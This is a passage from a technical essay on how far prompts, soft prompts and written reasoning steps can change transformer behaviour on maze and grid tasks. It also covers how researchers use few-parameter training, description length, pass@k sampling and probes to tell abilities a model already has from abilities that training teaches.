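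new score = a² · C + a(1 − a) · (F_i + G_j) + (1 − a)² · s_ij

Here C is a constant, F_i depends only on the token that is collecting information, G_j depends only on the token it may attend to, and s_ij is the score without a prompt. When we compare token i's scores for two other tokens, C and F_i cancel, but G_j can change which token gets more attention. Suppose a is one half and, without a prompt, the left cell's score is 1.39 higher than the upper cell's, which gives it four times as much attention. If G is 4 higher for the upper cell, the difference becomes (1.39 − 4) / 4 = −0.65, and the upper cell gets almost twice as much attention as the left one.

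G_j can favour walls over open cells, or one part of the grid over another, but it favours the same tokens whichever cell is collecting the information. "The cell above this one" is a relation between two tokens, and in the formula only s_ij can represent it. The prompt shrinks s_ij without changing its content, whereas fine-tuning can change the content. Real transformers have dozens of layers, with an MLP between attention layers, so a prompt can have much more complicated effects. Petrov and colleagues think prompting is still less expressive than full fine-tuning, but they don't prove how large the difference is in a deep network.

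*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of large language models, with longer prefixes changing them more, but still perform badly. The paper infers that fixed attention does not cause the poor performance. Its measurements are compatible with the theorem, since a prefix always changes how much attention the text gets overall and can change the ratios in later layers. But they weaken the simplest explanation, that real models fail because a prompt can't redirect their attention.

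The effect of a prompt also depends on the model's position encodings, which mark where each token is in the text. If every position has its own vector, putting ten tokens in front of a maze moves each cell to a new position and changes its keys and queries. Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, encode distances between tokens instead, so text in front of the maze leaves the distances inside it unchanged.

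Text placed after the maze is another exception. Its tokens can attend to the maze, so in deeper layers their keys and values depend on what the maze contains, unlike those of a prefix. The same is true of text that the model writes itself, which also differs from one maze to the next. Petrov and colleagues leave open whether instructions at the end are more powerful than instructions at the beginning. The theorem doesn't cover rewriting the maze in another format, because that changes the original tokens.

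### How much a soft prompt can do and store

A soft prompt consists of freely chosen vectors, so it can do everything a prompt made of real tokens can do, and more. Any limit on soft prompts therefore also applies to ordinary prompts. When Petrov and colleagues put each of LLaMA-7B's 32,000 tokens at the start, they got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single free vector instead, they found 46,812 different continuations of ten tokens without an exhaustive search.

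Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that soft prompts of any length can fail on two training examples. The theorem covers a one-layer transformer, under mild conditions on its weights. Both examples end in the same token, but the network must produce a different output vector at that token for each. By the formula for one head, the prompt pushes both outputs in the same direction, varying only in strength. Wang and colleagues choose the examples so that no single direction works for both, much as in the two grids above.

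They also ran the experiment, with three such pairs of examples and vectors of ten numbers. Adding vectors to the prompt reduced the error only up to a certain prompt length. Training the MLP, fully or with a rank-2 LoRA, brought the error almost to zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that, for n unrelated examples, a soft prompt may need at least n vectors, while LoRA needs at most a number of parameters proportional to n. Because the minimum for prompts and the maximum for LoRA grow at the same rate, these results don't clearly favor LoRA. Wang and colleagues say the comparison only partly explains prompt tuning's weaker results.

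The theorem for deep networks has stricter conditions. It applies when every part of every layer brings different inputs closer together by some minimum factor, before the layer adds the original input back. A soft prompt that meets this condition cannot make the network give two different inputs exactly the same output vector. This is a smaller obstacle for mazes than it seems, because two mazes can share the answer "C" even if their output vectors differ. The model only has to give C the highest probability in both cases. The theorem on two examples has the same weakness, since it also requires exact vectors.

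Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, drop the special conditions and prove two bounds for transformers of any depth. First, the number of unrelated question-and-answer pairs that a prompt can reliably store grows at most in proportion to its length. Second, beyond some number of questions K, the share of possible answer sets that prompts of any length could produce falls exponentially with the number of questions. K depends on the transformer's weights and on how large its input vectors may be.

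Counting bits gives a similar bound for a prompt made of real tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 500 tokens carries at most 7,800 bits. A route of six moves, each in one of four directions, takes 12 bits, so the prompt could store no more than 650 arbitrary routes. The LoRA matrices for the single weight matrix described at the start contain 524,288 numbers, or about 8.4 million bits at 16 bits each.

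These bounds apply to memorizing unrelated answers. Routes through mazes follow a rule that a person can state in a sentence. If a model can already carry out each part of the rule, a short prompt may be enough for every maze, and the bounds don't apply. They matter when the prompt has to supply something that doesn't compress, such as a large table of facts or many small corrections to how the model reads a grid.

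### Prompts made of real tokens

Yu, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) show in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether some prompt brings a model's loss on a given set of questions below a given level, even for a single question. The result covers prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the length of the longest answer. No known method is always fast for NP-complete problems, and finding the best prompt is at least as hard.

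The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a specially built transformer, so it concerns the worst case. Searching for a good prompt for Llama-8b may be much easier. Unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false, the theorem rules out a fast procedure that correctly determines, for every model and task, whether a good prompt exists.

Yu and colleagues also prove that no single transformer can use such prompts to give every possible set of answers to certain questions. As the prompt gets longer, it makes up more of the input, and the outputs for different questions become more similar. If the prompt is long enough, the model gives nearly the same answer to all questions that have the same length and end in the same token.

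Mazes of one size drawn in text are such questions, but a "long enough" prompt can be very long. The 4 by 4 maze at the start takes 20 tokens if every cell and line break is one token. Suppose a head's scores can range from −5 to 5. If the maze's tokens get 5 and the prompt's get −5, the maze keeps half of the attention behind a prompt of 440,000 tokens (20 · e^10). So although the theorem guarantees that the maze eventually fades, this may not happen within the prompts people use.

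Another result is that a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the average loss per token if the answer is long enough. Such a prompt can still determine how the answer begins, and the beginning can determine the rest. In the experiment of Wu and colleagues, one sentence got GPT-4 to redraw the map after every move. This is consistent with the result because the loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct answer so far. Once the first few maps are on the page, the model can predict the next ones from them, and the original sentence adds little.

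Yu and colleagues also bound how far a prompt's success on N questions can differ from its success on new ones. If the prompt has at most L tokens and the vocabulary has T, then with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most

(√(8 L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

For a prompt of 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound guarantees a difference below 10 points only after about 4.4 million questions (at δ = 0.05). It has to cover every prompt of that length, including those a search picked because they happened to suit the sample. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh mazes needs far fewer questions, since 1,000 mazes give a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

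### Why prompting can still be Turing complete

Other theorists have proved that prompting is Turing complete, so a suitable prompt can make a transformer carry out any computation a computer can, given enough steps and memory. Yu and colleagues attribute this result to Qiu and colleagues (2025) and explain that it doesn't contradict their own because the proofs make different assumptions about the transformer. In the proof of Turing completeness, the mathematician first builds a network to run programs, then supplies the program as a prompt. The proofs of limits concern what prompts can do with a given network, or with any network at all.

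Wang and colleagues prove a positive theorem of the same kind. For any desired accuracy, they construct a transformer that can approximate every function in a large class of smooth functions, with a different soft prompt for each. Roughly, they divide the inputs and outputs into a fine grid, so that only finitely many functions remain, and build a network that contains all of them and uses the prompt only as a number to select one.

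Such constructions can require impossibly large prompts. Meyer and colleagues calculated that one of them, by Hu and colleagues (2025), would need a prompt of more than 10^(10^640) numbers to memorize two pairs of two-token texts with vectors as large as those of BERT, an older Google model. For comparison, the universe has about 10^80 atoms.

Pre-training isn't designed to build a network that runs programs, but it may produce a rough version of one. On StepGame, GPT-4 gained far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo from the same written method. The more reliably a model can follow any written procedure, the less the limits on prompting matter, because a prompt can spell out the method. The method would still have to fit in the prompt and be simple enough for the model to follow without mistakes.

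In any standard transformer, a prefix that doesn't change the text's own vectors also leaves the first layer's ratios unchanged, and a prompt of a given length can hold only a limited amount of information. It is only a conjecture that these limits caused the 55-point gap on Llama-8b's turning-walker routes. The rank-1 LoRA of Snell and colleagues is suggestive, because it made weak models succeed where soft prompts hardly helped. But no theorem here shows that a better prompt would have failed on those routes.

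### Written steps as extra computation

A transformer does a fixed amount of sequential work for each token it writes. A model with 32 layers can run only those 32 layers in sequence during one pass. If the model has to answer immediately, it must read the maze, find the route and choose the answer within those 32 layers. A longer prompt adds tokens for each layer to process in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

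A chain of thought adds sequential work because each token the model writes enters the first layer of the next pass. In a 32-layer model, a hundred written tokens allow up to 3,200 layers of sequential computation. The written tokens also depend on the maze, so the limit on a fixed prefix doesn't apply to them.

A token, however, carries little information. Later tokens can use vectors that the network computed earlier, but only at higher layers, where fewer layers remain to process them. To process a result through the full network again, the model has to write it down. For a walker on a grid, this means recording both the walker's position and the direction it faces, because the next move depends on both.

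Suppose a walker starts at (0,0) facing north and gets three instructions, each to turn and take one step. The table compares the correct record with that of a model that ignores the heading and treats "right" as east and "left" as west.

| Instruction | Correct heading and position | Position if the heading is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Right | east, (1,0) | (1,0) |
| Right | south, (1,−1) | (2,0) |
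| Left | east, (2,−1) | (1,0) |

Both get the first step right, so the error shows up only on the longer route. This would fit Qwen-72b's steep drop between one-step and four-step paths. Asking such a model to write out more steps doesn't help, because each step starts from a wrong record.

Even a nearly reliable model accumulates errors, as Gemma3 seemed to on its longer mazes. If the errors are independent and the model never notices them, training that raises accuracy per step from 97% to 99.5% would raise the success rate on a 23-step route from about 50% to 89%. An observer could easily mistake that gain for a new ability. This may be part of what happened with Llama-8b, since training on written steps could make each step more reliable as well as teach the model which facts to record.

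These tasks may not need the extra depth. A walker's heading is the starting direction plus the sum of all turns so far, and its position is the sum of the resulting steps. A network can compute sums in parallel, so a few layers could in principle handle a fairly long route. Small mazes can also be solved in a few rounds. If a network first links neighbouring open cells, then joins up its existing links in each further round, the distance it covers doubles every time. Five doublings connect cells up to 32 steps apart, more than any shortest path in a 5 by 5 maze. A model with 32 layers has enough depth for this, but pre-training may never have produced the circuit. The architecture does limit depth, but it is a guess that small mazes exceed that limit, and missing or unreliable circuits could explain the same failures.

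### A grid as one line of tokens

Text gives a transformer only one dimension. If every cell and line break is one token, and rows and columns are numbered from zero, then the cell in row r and column c of a grid w cells wide has position

r · (w + 1) + c

A cell's left neighbour is one token back, and the cell above it is w + 1 tokens back, where w is the width of the grid. The cell above is therefore 5 tokens back in the 4 by 4 maze, 11 in a 10 by 10 grid and 301 in the largest grids of Bai and colleagues. In ordinary prose, neighbouring tokens usually have more to do with each other than tokens at some fixed larger distance, so pre-training could plausibly produce a head that puts a weight of 0.8 on the left cell and 0.2 on the upper one. The model needs a head that gives the most weight to the token exactly w + 1 back, and that distance changes with the grid.

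Real tokenizers make the problem worse, because they often merge repeated characters. Consider the top two rows of a grid without spaces:

```
S...#
##..#
```

Suppose the tokenizer has single tokens for "...", "##" and "..". With a line break at the end of each row, the model then receives

S | ... | # | line break | ## | .. | # | line break

The second and third cells of the top row are now both inside the second token. The cell below the second is in the fifth token, and the cell below the third is in the sixth. A cell and its vertical neighbour are no longer a fixed number of tokens apart, so the model has to know how many characters each token contains. Merging can still help with other questions, as it apparently did when models had to locate an X in Bai and colleagues' grids.

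Other formats remove the need for a distance. A list of connected cells puts the coordinates of two vertically connected cells next to each other, which may be why most of the commercial models did better on lists than on drawings when they reasoned in writing. AlphaMaze's tokens give each cell's row and column, so an attention head can find the cell above by matching coordinates. Prompting the model to convert the drawing into a list first can have a similar effect, if the model can read the drawing well enough.

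Fine-tuning on drawn mazes could instead adjust the queries and keys until some head attends to the token at the right distance. The gain would be real but possibly narrow, because a model trained only on drawings five cells wide might learn only to attend six tokens back. Adding a column of walls to the right side of every test maze would reveal this. The routes would stay the same, but the cell above would be seven tokens back, so a model that had learned only the six-token distance would start to fail.

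## Telling an ability brought out from an ability taught

Suppose that after training on drawn mazes, a model has an attention head that reliably attends to the cell above. The head may have done this weakly before, or training may have built it from nothing. Scores alone can't show which happened, so researchers have also measured how small a change to the weights is enough to produce an ability, how much information a model takes from its examples, whether the same training works on smaller models, how often a model succeeds over many attempts before fine-tuning, and what its activations contain at that point. All of these measurements can mislead, and few come from spatial tasks.

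### How few trained parameters are enough

A training run that changes only a few numbers can't put much into a model, so a large gain from such a run suggests that most of the ability was already there. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a conference paper from 2025, tests this by choosing parameters at random, training only those and keeping the rest fixed. The result is a share of the gain from full fine-tuning:

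share recovered = (score with p trained parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The pattern held across task formats, subjects, and model families and sizes, including reasoning models.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. If the curve runs over the logarithm of p, it has the form

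share recovered = 1 / (1 + (p₅₀ / p)^b)

where p₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and b sets the steepness. Take an invented task on which 50 parameters recover half and 5,000 recover 95%. Then b is about 0.64, and the curve predicts 19% for 5 parameters and 81% for 500. For a task that the model has to learn from the beginning, the whole curve should lie further to the right.

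Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, give a more detailed picture for mathematics. Even at rank 1, ordinary LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trains about 3 million numbers. Their variant, TinyLoRA, splits each weight matrix W into its main directions and changes only how these combine:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Training changes only the numbers v, which many layers can share. The researchers trained with GRPO, rewarding an attempt only if its final answer was exactly right.

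The table gives the share recovered on the average of six mathematics benchmarks, worked out from their scores for two instruction-tuned Qwen models.

| Model | Trained parameters | Average score | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0 | 32.7% | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1% | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0% | 80% |
| | all | 48.0% | 100% |
| 7 billion parameters | 0 | 40.3% | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1% | 66% |
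| | 196 | 53.2% | 87% |
| | all | 55.2% | 100% |

Thirteen 16-bit parameters can hold at most 208 bits, about as much as a 13-token prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000. In practice they probably hold less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and Morris et al. (2025) estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, 13 parameters would hold 26 to 47 bits, although both estimates are for whole models and may not apply to a small update. Even at 208 bits, nearly everything the 7-billion-parameter model used to gain its 10 points must already have been in its weights.

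This is close to what we would expect from a latent ability that prompting can't bring out. But Morris and colleagues did not search for prompts, so a short instruction might have had the same effect. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only its style had to change, in particular towards longer answers, which users can often request in a prompt.

The untrained score also needs checking. The paper reports that training 13 parameters raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. But in the paper's comparison across six benchmarks, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, a figure taken from another team. Measured from that score, the gain falls from 15 points to about 3. A difference in the prompt or the scoring could explain why the two untrained scores differ.

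The number of parameters needed also depends on the training method and the model family. With supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, training 13 parameters brought the model to only 83%. The researchers think this is because supervised training pushes a model to copy every detail of an example answer, including the many that don't matter, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A test with supervised training could therefore make an ability look taught when training a few parameters with a reward would have brought it out. Llama needed around ten times as many parameters as Qwen for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training.

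If training a few parameters doesn't produce an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since training different parameters might have worked. But the choice of parameters may not matter much, since Rios (2025) found that training randomly selected parameters works about as well as LoRA when both train a similar number.

Training only a few parameters could in principle teach a simple new skill, since a rule such as "change the walker's heading before each step" fits easily into 208 bits. In the toy experiments of Petrov and colleagues, a rank-1 LoRA taught a small network to count digits, which it could not do before. Success with few parameters is therefore more convincing evidence that a model already had an ability when the ability needs a lot of information, as school mathematics does, than when the model lacked only one step of a procedure.

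### Counting the bits a model takes in

The number of trained parameters limits how much a model can learn but doesn't measure how much it learned. To measure that, Donoway and colleagues define excess description length (EDL), which builds on a way of sending data called sequential, or prequential, coding.

Imagine sending the answers of a training set to someone who already has the questions and an identical copy of the model. If the model gives the first right answer a probability of p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for it. An expected answer is therefore cheap to send and a surprising one is expensive. Both copies of the model then train on that answer, and the sender uses the updated model to encode the second. The total cost for n answers is the description length:

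MDL = Σ −log₂ p_{i−1}(y_i | x_i)

Here p_{i−1} is the prediction of the model after training on the first i − 1 examples. Part of this cost would remain even if the sender had used the final model from the start. Subtracting that part leaves the information about the task that the model absorbed:

EDL = MDL − n · L_test

L_test is the final model's average loss, in bits, on new questions.

Take a model that begins by guessing among the four options of a maze question, and suppose that each training example halves its loss.

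| Question | Probability of the right answer before training on it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 3 | 71% | 0.5 bits |
| 4 | 84% | 0.25 bits |

The total is 3.75 bits. After the fourth example, the model gives the right answer to a new question a probability of 92%, a loss of 0.125 bits. The loss on four new answers would be 0.5 bits, so the EDL is 3.75 − 0.5 = 3.25 bits. The model went from guessing to near mastery on about 3 bits of information, and more examples would never bring the total above 4 bits. It evidently needed to learn only which of a few existing abilities to use.

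Donoway and colleagues also work out a simple case of teaching. The task consists of K separate pieces, each example shows one piece at random, and the model can handle a piece only after seeing it. If learning a piece lowers the loss on it by Δ bits, the expected EDL after n examples is roughly

EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

The next table compares this case, with 100 pieces worth 2 bits each, with the model that halves its loss every time.

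| Examples | Brought out: total bits | Bits per example | Taught: total bits | Bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.25 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 0.04 | 53 | 0.53 |
| 179 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 107 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 0.004 | 200 | 0.20 |

When training brings out an ability the model already has, the bits per example fall from the start because later examples add little. When training teaches a new ability, the bits per example rise at first, because early examples cover too few pieces of knowledge to help with new questions and each additional example makes the model's knowledge more complete. They peak at about 1.8 examples per piece and then fall. The total is also much larger for teaching, at 200 bits compared with 4.

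When a task needs both an answer format and a skill, the model makes quick early gains by learning the format. The bits per example can then drop and rise again as the model learns the skill. An experimenter who stopped at the drop would wrongly conclude that the ability was latent. To avoid this, Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

### What the experiments on bits found

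*Bits That Count*, the empirical companion to this theory, tested the two patterns on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. The models included Llama 3 (1 to 8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (1.5 to 14 billion) and TinyStories-1B. The paper found the falling curve for elicitation and the early rise for teaching across these models. When the ability was latent, a few bits from a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

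Deciding which abilities were latent by looking at these curves would have been circular, so Donoway and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then trained it on a task that needed the skill. They report that this preparation turned a teaching curve into an elicitation curve and cut the information needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. As a second check, they shuffled the answers so that there was nothing general to learn, and the EDL fell to almost zero.

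The researchers also looked at when a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. This happened above roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when training brought out an ability, and above about 1 bit per parameter when training taught one. At the rate for abilities brought out, the invented 4-bit task would need between 40 and 400 trained parameters. That is the same order of magnitude as the counts from random parameters, but they have no theory that explains the thresholds.

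EDL has weaknesses as a test of whether an ability was latent. It depends on how the model is trained, and a learning rate that is too low can inflate the total because early answers take more bits to encode. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it can't be calculated for TinyLoRA's rewards or the second stage of AlphaMaze. It also counts any improvement in prediction, even if the model has only learned a shortcut that happens to work on the test mazes as well.

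The larger difficulty is interpreting a low EDL. It shows that a model was close to having an ability, but closeness comes in degrees. If Llama-8b could already turn a heading and add a step, and only failed to carry the heading forward, a few bits might fix that. It would be equally reasonable to call the ability latent, because the main parts were already in the weights, and to say that training taught the missing step. EDL is useful even if people disagree about the word "latent", because it measures how much information training would need to supply.

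### The same small training on models of different sizes

If a tiny amount of training helps a large model but not a small one, the large model probably already had most of the ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports such a result on mathematical and logical reasoning for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on only 29 written solutions from DeepSeek's R1. The 32-billion-parameter model recovered substantial reasoning performance, while the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved a little or got worse.

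To test whether the large model did better only because it had more weights to train, the researchers used a rank-1 LoRA, which had 0.03% as many trainable parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, also used a rank-1 LoRA on a Qwen model of this size and recovered 73% to 90% of the benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. They found that parts of the update became active for specific reasoning behaviours, so its effects were at least partly interpretable.

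A rank-1 LoRA can still train many parameters. If 0.03% refers to the model's 32 billion parameters, this one trained nearly 10 million, far more than the 13 that Morris and colleagues trained. The number of examples is a stronger limit on what this experiment could have taught the model, but even 29 solutions can run to many thousands of tokens.

The small models' loss on unseen solutions fell because they learned to predict text that looks like R1's reasoning, but they barely got better at reaching right answers. EDL calculated over the full text of these solutions would be positive, even though little of that information was useful for solving problems. Similarly, a model trained on mazes could learn to write "this is a dead end, I'll go back" in the right style but still walk into walls.

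Larger models also tend to learn more from the same data, including data on things they don't know, so a difference between sizes can't show whether the larger model already had an ability or was better at learning it. The test with 29 solutions may also miss latent abilities. A Qwen2.5 model of 7 billion parameters seemed to have little to bring out on that test, but Morris and colleagues raised the mathematics average of a model of that size and family by 10 points by training only 13 parameters with rewards. The benchmarks may differ, but the most likely explanation is that copying R1's solutions was a poor way to bring out what the smaller model could do.

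Morris and colleagues did see the same trend with size. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning, even in absolute numbers. This result and the finding that fine-tuning helps weaker snapshots of a model before prompting does both support the idea that abilities become easier to reach as models improve, but they are weaker evidence about any particular failure.

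### Giving the model many attempts

An untrained model may already solve a problem occasionally. To measure this, researchers let it write n answers, count the c correct ones, and estimate the chance that at least one of k answers is right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one of ten answers is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. When each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@k can find the right answer but rarely does, so training might only need to make it do so more often.

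In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested whether a model learns a fact more easily if it can already recall it occasionally. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the identifiers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, and called a fact latent if at least one of 50 sampled answers was right. During fine-tuning, the model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the data, compared with 11.4 for the others. After 20 passes, it had learned 98% of the latent facts and 70% of the rest. Sampling therefore predicted how fast the model would learn a fact much better than whether it would learn it. It is unclear whether skills behave the same way, since a model can't memorize a route through a maze it hasn't seen.

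Spatial tests often have only a few options, so their answers are easier to guess than seven-digit identifiers. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave nine models five attempts at each question in two spatial benchmarks. One has 1,500 multiple-choice questions about 10 by 10 mazes, such as how many turns a path has. The other describes the positions of several objects and asks how two of them relate. Every model scored higher when the researchers counted the best of its five attempts. On the questions about objects, GPT-4o had the lowest best-of-five score, but that score was within 5.5 points of the best reasoning model's average on a single attempt. Balachandran and colleagues take such a small difference as a sign that a model trained to check and choose among its own answers could nearly close the gap.

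Guessing could produce much of that gain. With four options, five blind guesses include the right one with probability

1 − 0.75⁵ = 76%

Suppose a model can work out 60% of the questions and guesses at the rest. It scores 70% with one attempt and 91% with the best of five, even though it has no hidden ability on the other 40%. The correction for chance still works if it uses the guessing score for the same number of attempts. For five attempts that score is 0.763, and (0.905 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763) gives the correct 60%. Real models don't guess evenly, so the corrected figure is approximate. Having the model write out the route would be better, because five blind guesses at a six-move route in the 4 by 4 maze succeed only about 0.1% of the time.

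However, a model can guess even a written route with enough attempts. A thousand random six-move sequences would include the one correct route about 22% of the time.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The best-known use of pass@k is in a dispute about what reinforcement learning does. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by rewarding right answers. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's solutions did seem to add new ways of reasoning.

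An invented example shows how the curves can cross. A base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80% of the problems and no chance on the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 45% |
| 10 | 32% | 50% |
| 100 | 80% | 50% |

The last row shows that the base model could solve more of the problems, although the first row alone would suggest that training had created an ability.

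Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that a right answer can follow from wrong reasoning. When they counted an attempt only if the reasoning and the answer were both right, the trained models stayed ahead of the base models even with many attempts. The objection is strong because the answers in AIME, a mathematics contest often used in these comparisons, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would have a 23% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. Base models surely don't guess uniformly, but a few lucky answers per problem are enough to raise pass@k.

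Another reply concerns how much training the models had. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for much longer, and on more kinds of problem. They report that the trained model solves some tasks that the original model failed in every attempt they made. The original model might still have a very small chance of solving them, but an ability that appears once in a million attempts is of little use without the training.

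Both positions can be partly right. If a reward depends only on the final answer, training needs an occasional success to reinforce, so it begins by strengthening what the model can already do. A model that learns to solve two-step mazes reliably will then sometimes solve four-step mazes, and training can reinforce those successes too. Rewards for single correct steps, which AlphaMaze used, make this easier. After enough rounds, the model may solve mazes that the original had practically no chance of solving, even though training only ever rewarded what the model could already produce at the time.

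Morris and colleagues also cite work that describes reinforcement learning as amplifying existing abilities. Their own result fits that view, since 13 parameters leave little room for new abilities. But it comes from short training on mathematics, so it is little evidence about long training on many tasks.

### Looking inside the model

A model's activations can contain information that its answers don't show. To look for it, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact from the activations while the language model's weights stay fixed. The simplest kind is linear. From a vector of activations h, it predicts

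estimate = w · h + b

and training changes only w and b. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models. From the activations for a place name, the probes could predict the place's latitude and longitude fairly well. The models had learned from text alone, yet their activations contained something like a map.

This shows that Llama 2 stored information about where places are, but not that it could use that information. A model whose activations encode the coordinates of Paris and Rome may still be unable to work out the direction from one to the other. Following a walker through an unfamiliar grid is even less like storing locations, because the model has to compute the walker's position anew for each route.

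*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) comes closer to that kind of task. Models had to count how often an item appeared in a sequence among distractors. When they answered immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time. In three of six models, a readout from the activations gave the exact count more often than the model's own answer did. The readout was also within one of the right count more often than the model's answer was exactly right, though coming within one is easier. So some models had a usable count that did not reach the answer. The same may be true for grids, because finding the cell above in a row of tokens also depends on keeping track of distances.

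A probe can be accurate even if the model has not done the relevant computation. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before it wrote anything, to identify what a request would require of a model. The probes were right on all three of the study's categories at once for 94% of 920 queries. But the wording of a request gives strong clues about what it requires, and the probes had learned from labelled requests. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model itself draws the same distinctions, or that it could do what the requests asked.

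If directions are fixed, the walker's final position on the grid is the number of moves right minus the number left, and the number up minus the number down. An attention head that averages over the instructions gives the proportion of each move, and if all routes are the same length, a linear probe can turn those proportions into a position. The probe would succeed even on a model that doesn't track the walker's position. If the walker turns, order matters. Suppose each instruction means turning and then taking one step. Starting at (0,0) facing north, "right, left" leads to (1,1), while "left, right" leads to (−1,1). Counting the instructions can't separate these two routes, so a probe that predicts the correct position for both is better evidence that the model has tracked the walker.

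Researchers can check whether the probe learned the task itself, rather than reading the information from the model, by training it on shuffled labels, which shows how much it can memorize. They can also measure how hard the probe was to train. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) applies a method by Voita and Titov that adds up the bits needed to encode the labels while the probe learns, much like the sum behind EDL. If two probes reach the same accuracy but one needed far more examples, its higher total suggests that the information was harder to extract.

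Even a well-controlled probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information. To test this, researchers can change the activations and see how the output changes. If a probe finds a direction that encodes the walker's heading, shifting the activations along it from north to east should rotate the rest of the predicted route by 90 degrees. If nothing changes, the model probably doesn't use that direction, or has a second copy of the information elsewhere.

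*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) reports that, during training, changing an image-generating model's internal representation made it produce the required image before ordinary prompts could. This is stronger evidence of a latent ability than a probe gives, because the model itself produces the result. But an intervention can supply part of the answer. If researchers insert the correct heading after every turn, a successful route shows only that the model can take steps when it is given the direction the walker faces. The evidence is best when one general change, chosen without knowing the individual answers, makes the model succeed on many new problems.

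### How the spatial results look under these tests

The spatial experiments described so far provide few of these measurements. Several teams used LoRA, but at a fixed size, so their results don't show how few parameters would have been enough. They report accuracy rather than EDL, which would be easy to add because it needs only the losses from the first pass through the training data and the loss on a test set. The answers to Llama-8b's 3,000 turning-walker routes would supply at most 36,000 bits if each route had six moves and the model began by guessing evenly. How much of that the model absorbed is unknown, and an EDL calculation would have to leave out the written steps in the training data or score them separately.

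Flan-T5-large scored better than the larger Llama-8b on the turning-walker routes, which is some evidence against a latent ability, although only Flan-T5-large had all its weights trained. Researchers have used sampling more often to study prompting than to study what training changed. A useful test would be to give the untrained AlphaMaze model a few hundred attempts per maze, with the tokens clearly explained, and see whether it succeeds more often than random moves would. The probes for place concern locations on a map, not positions in a maze.

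The large training sets are weaker evidence of teaching than they appear, because the models may not have needed all the examples. Dao and Vu used half a million worked mazes, but their model may have learned most of what it could from the first thousand.

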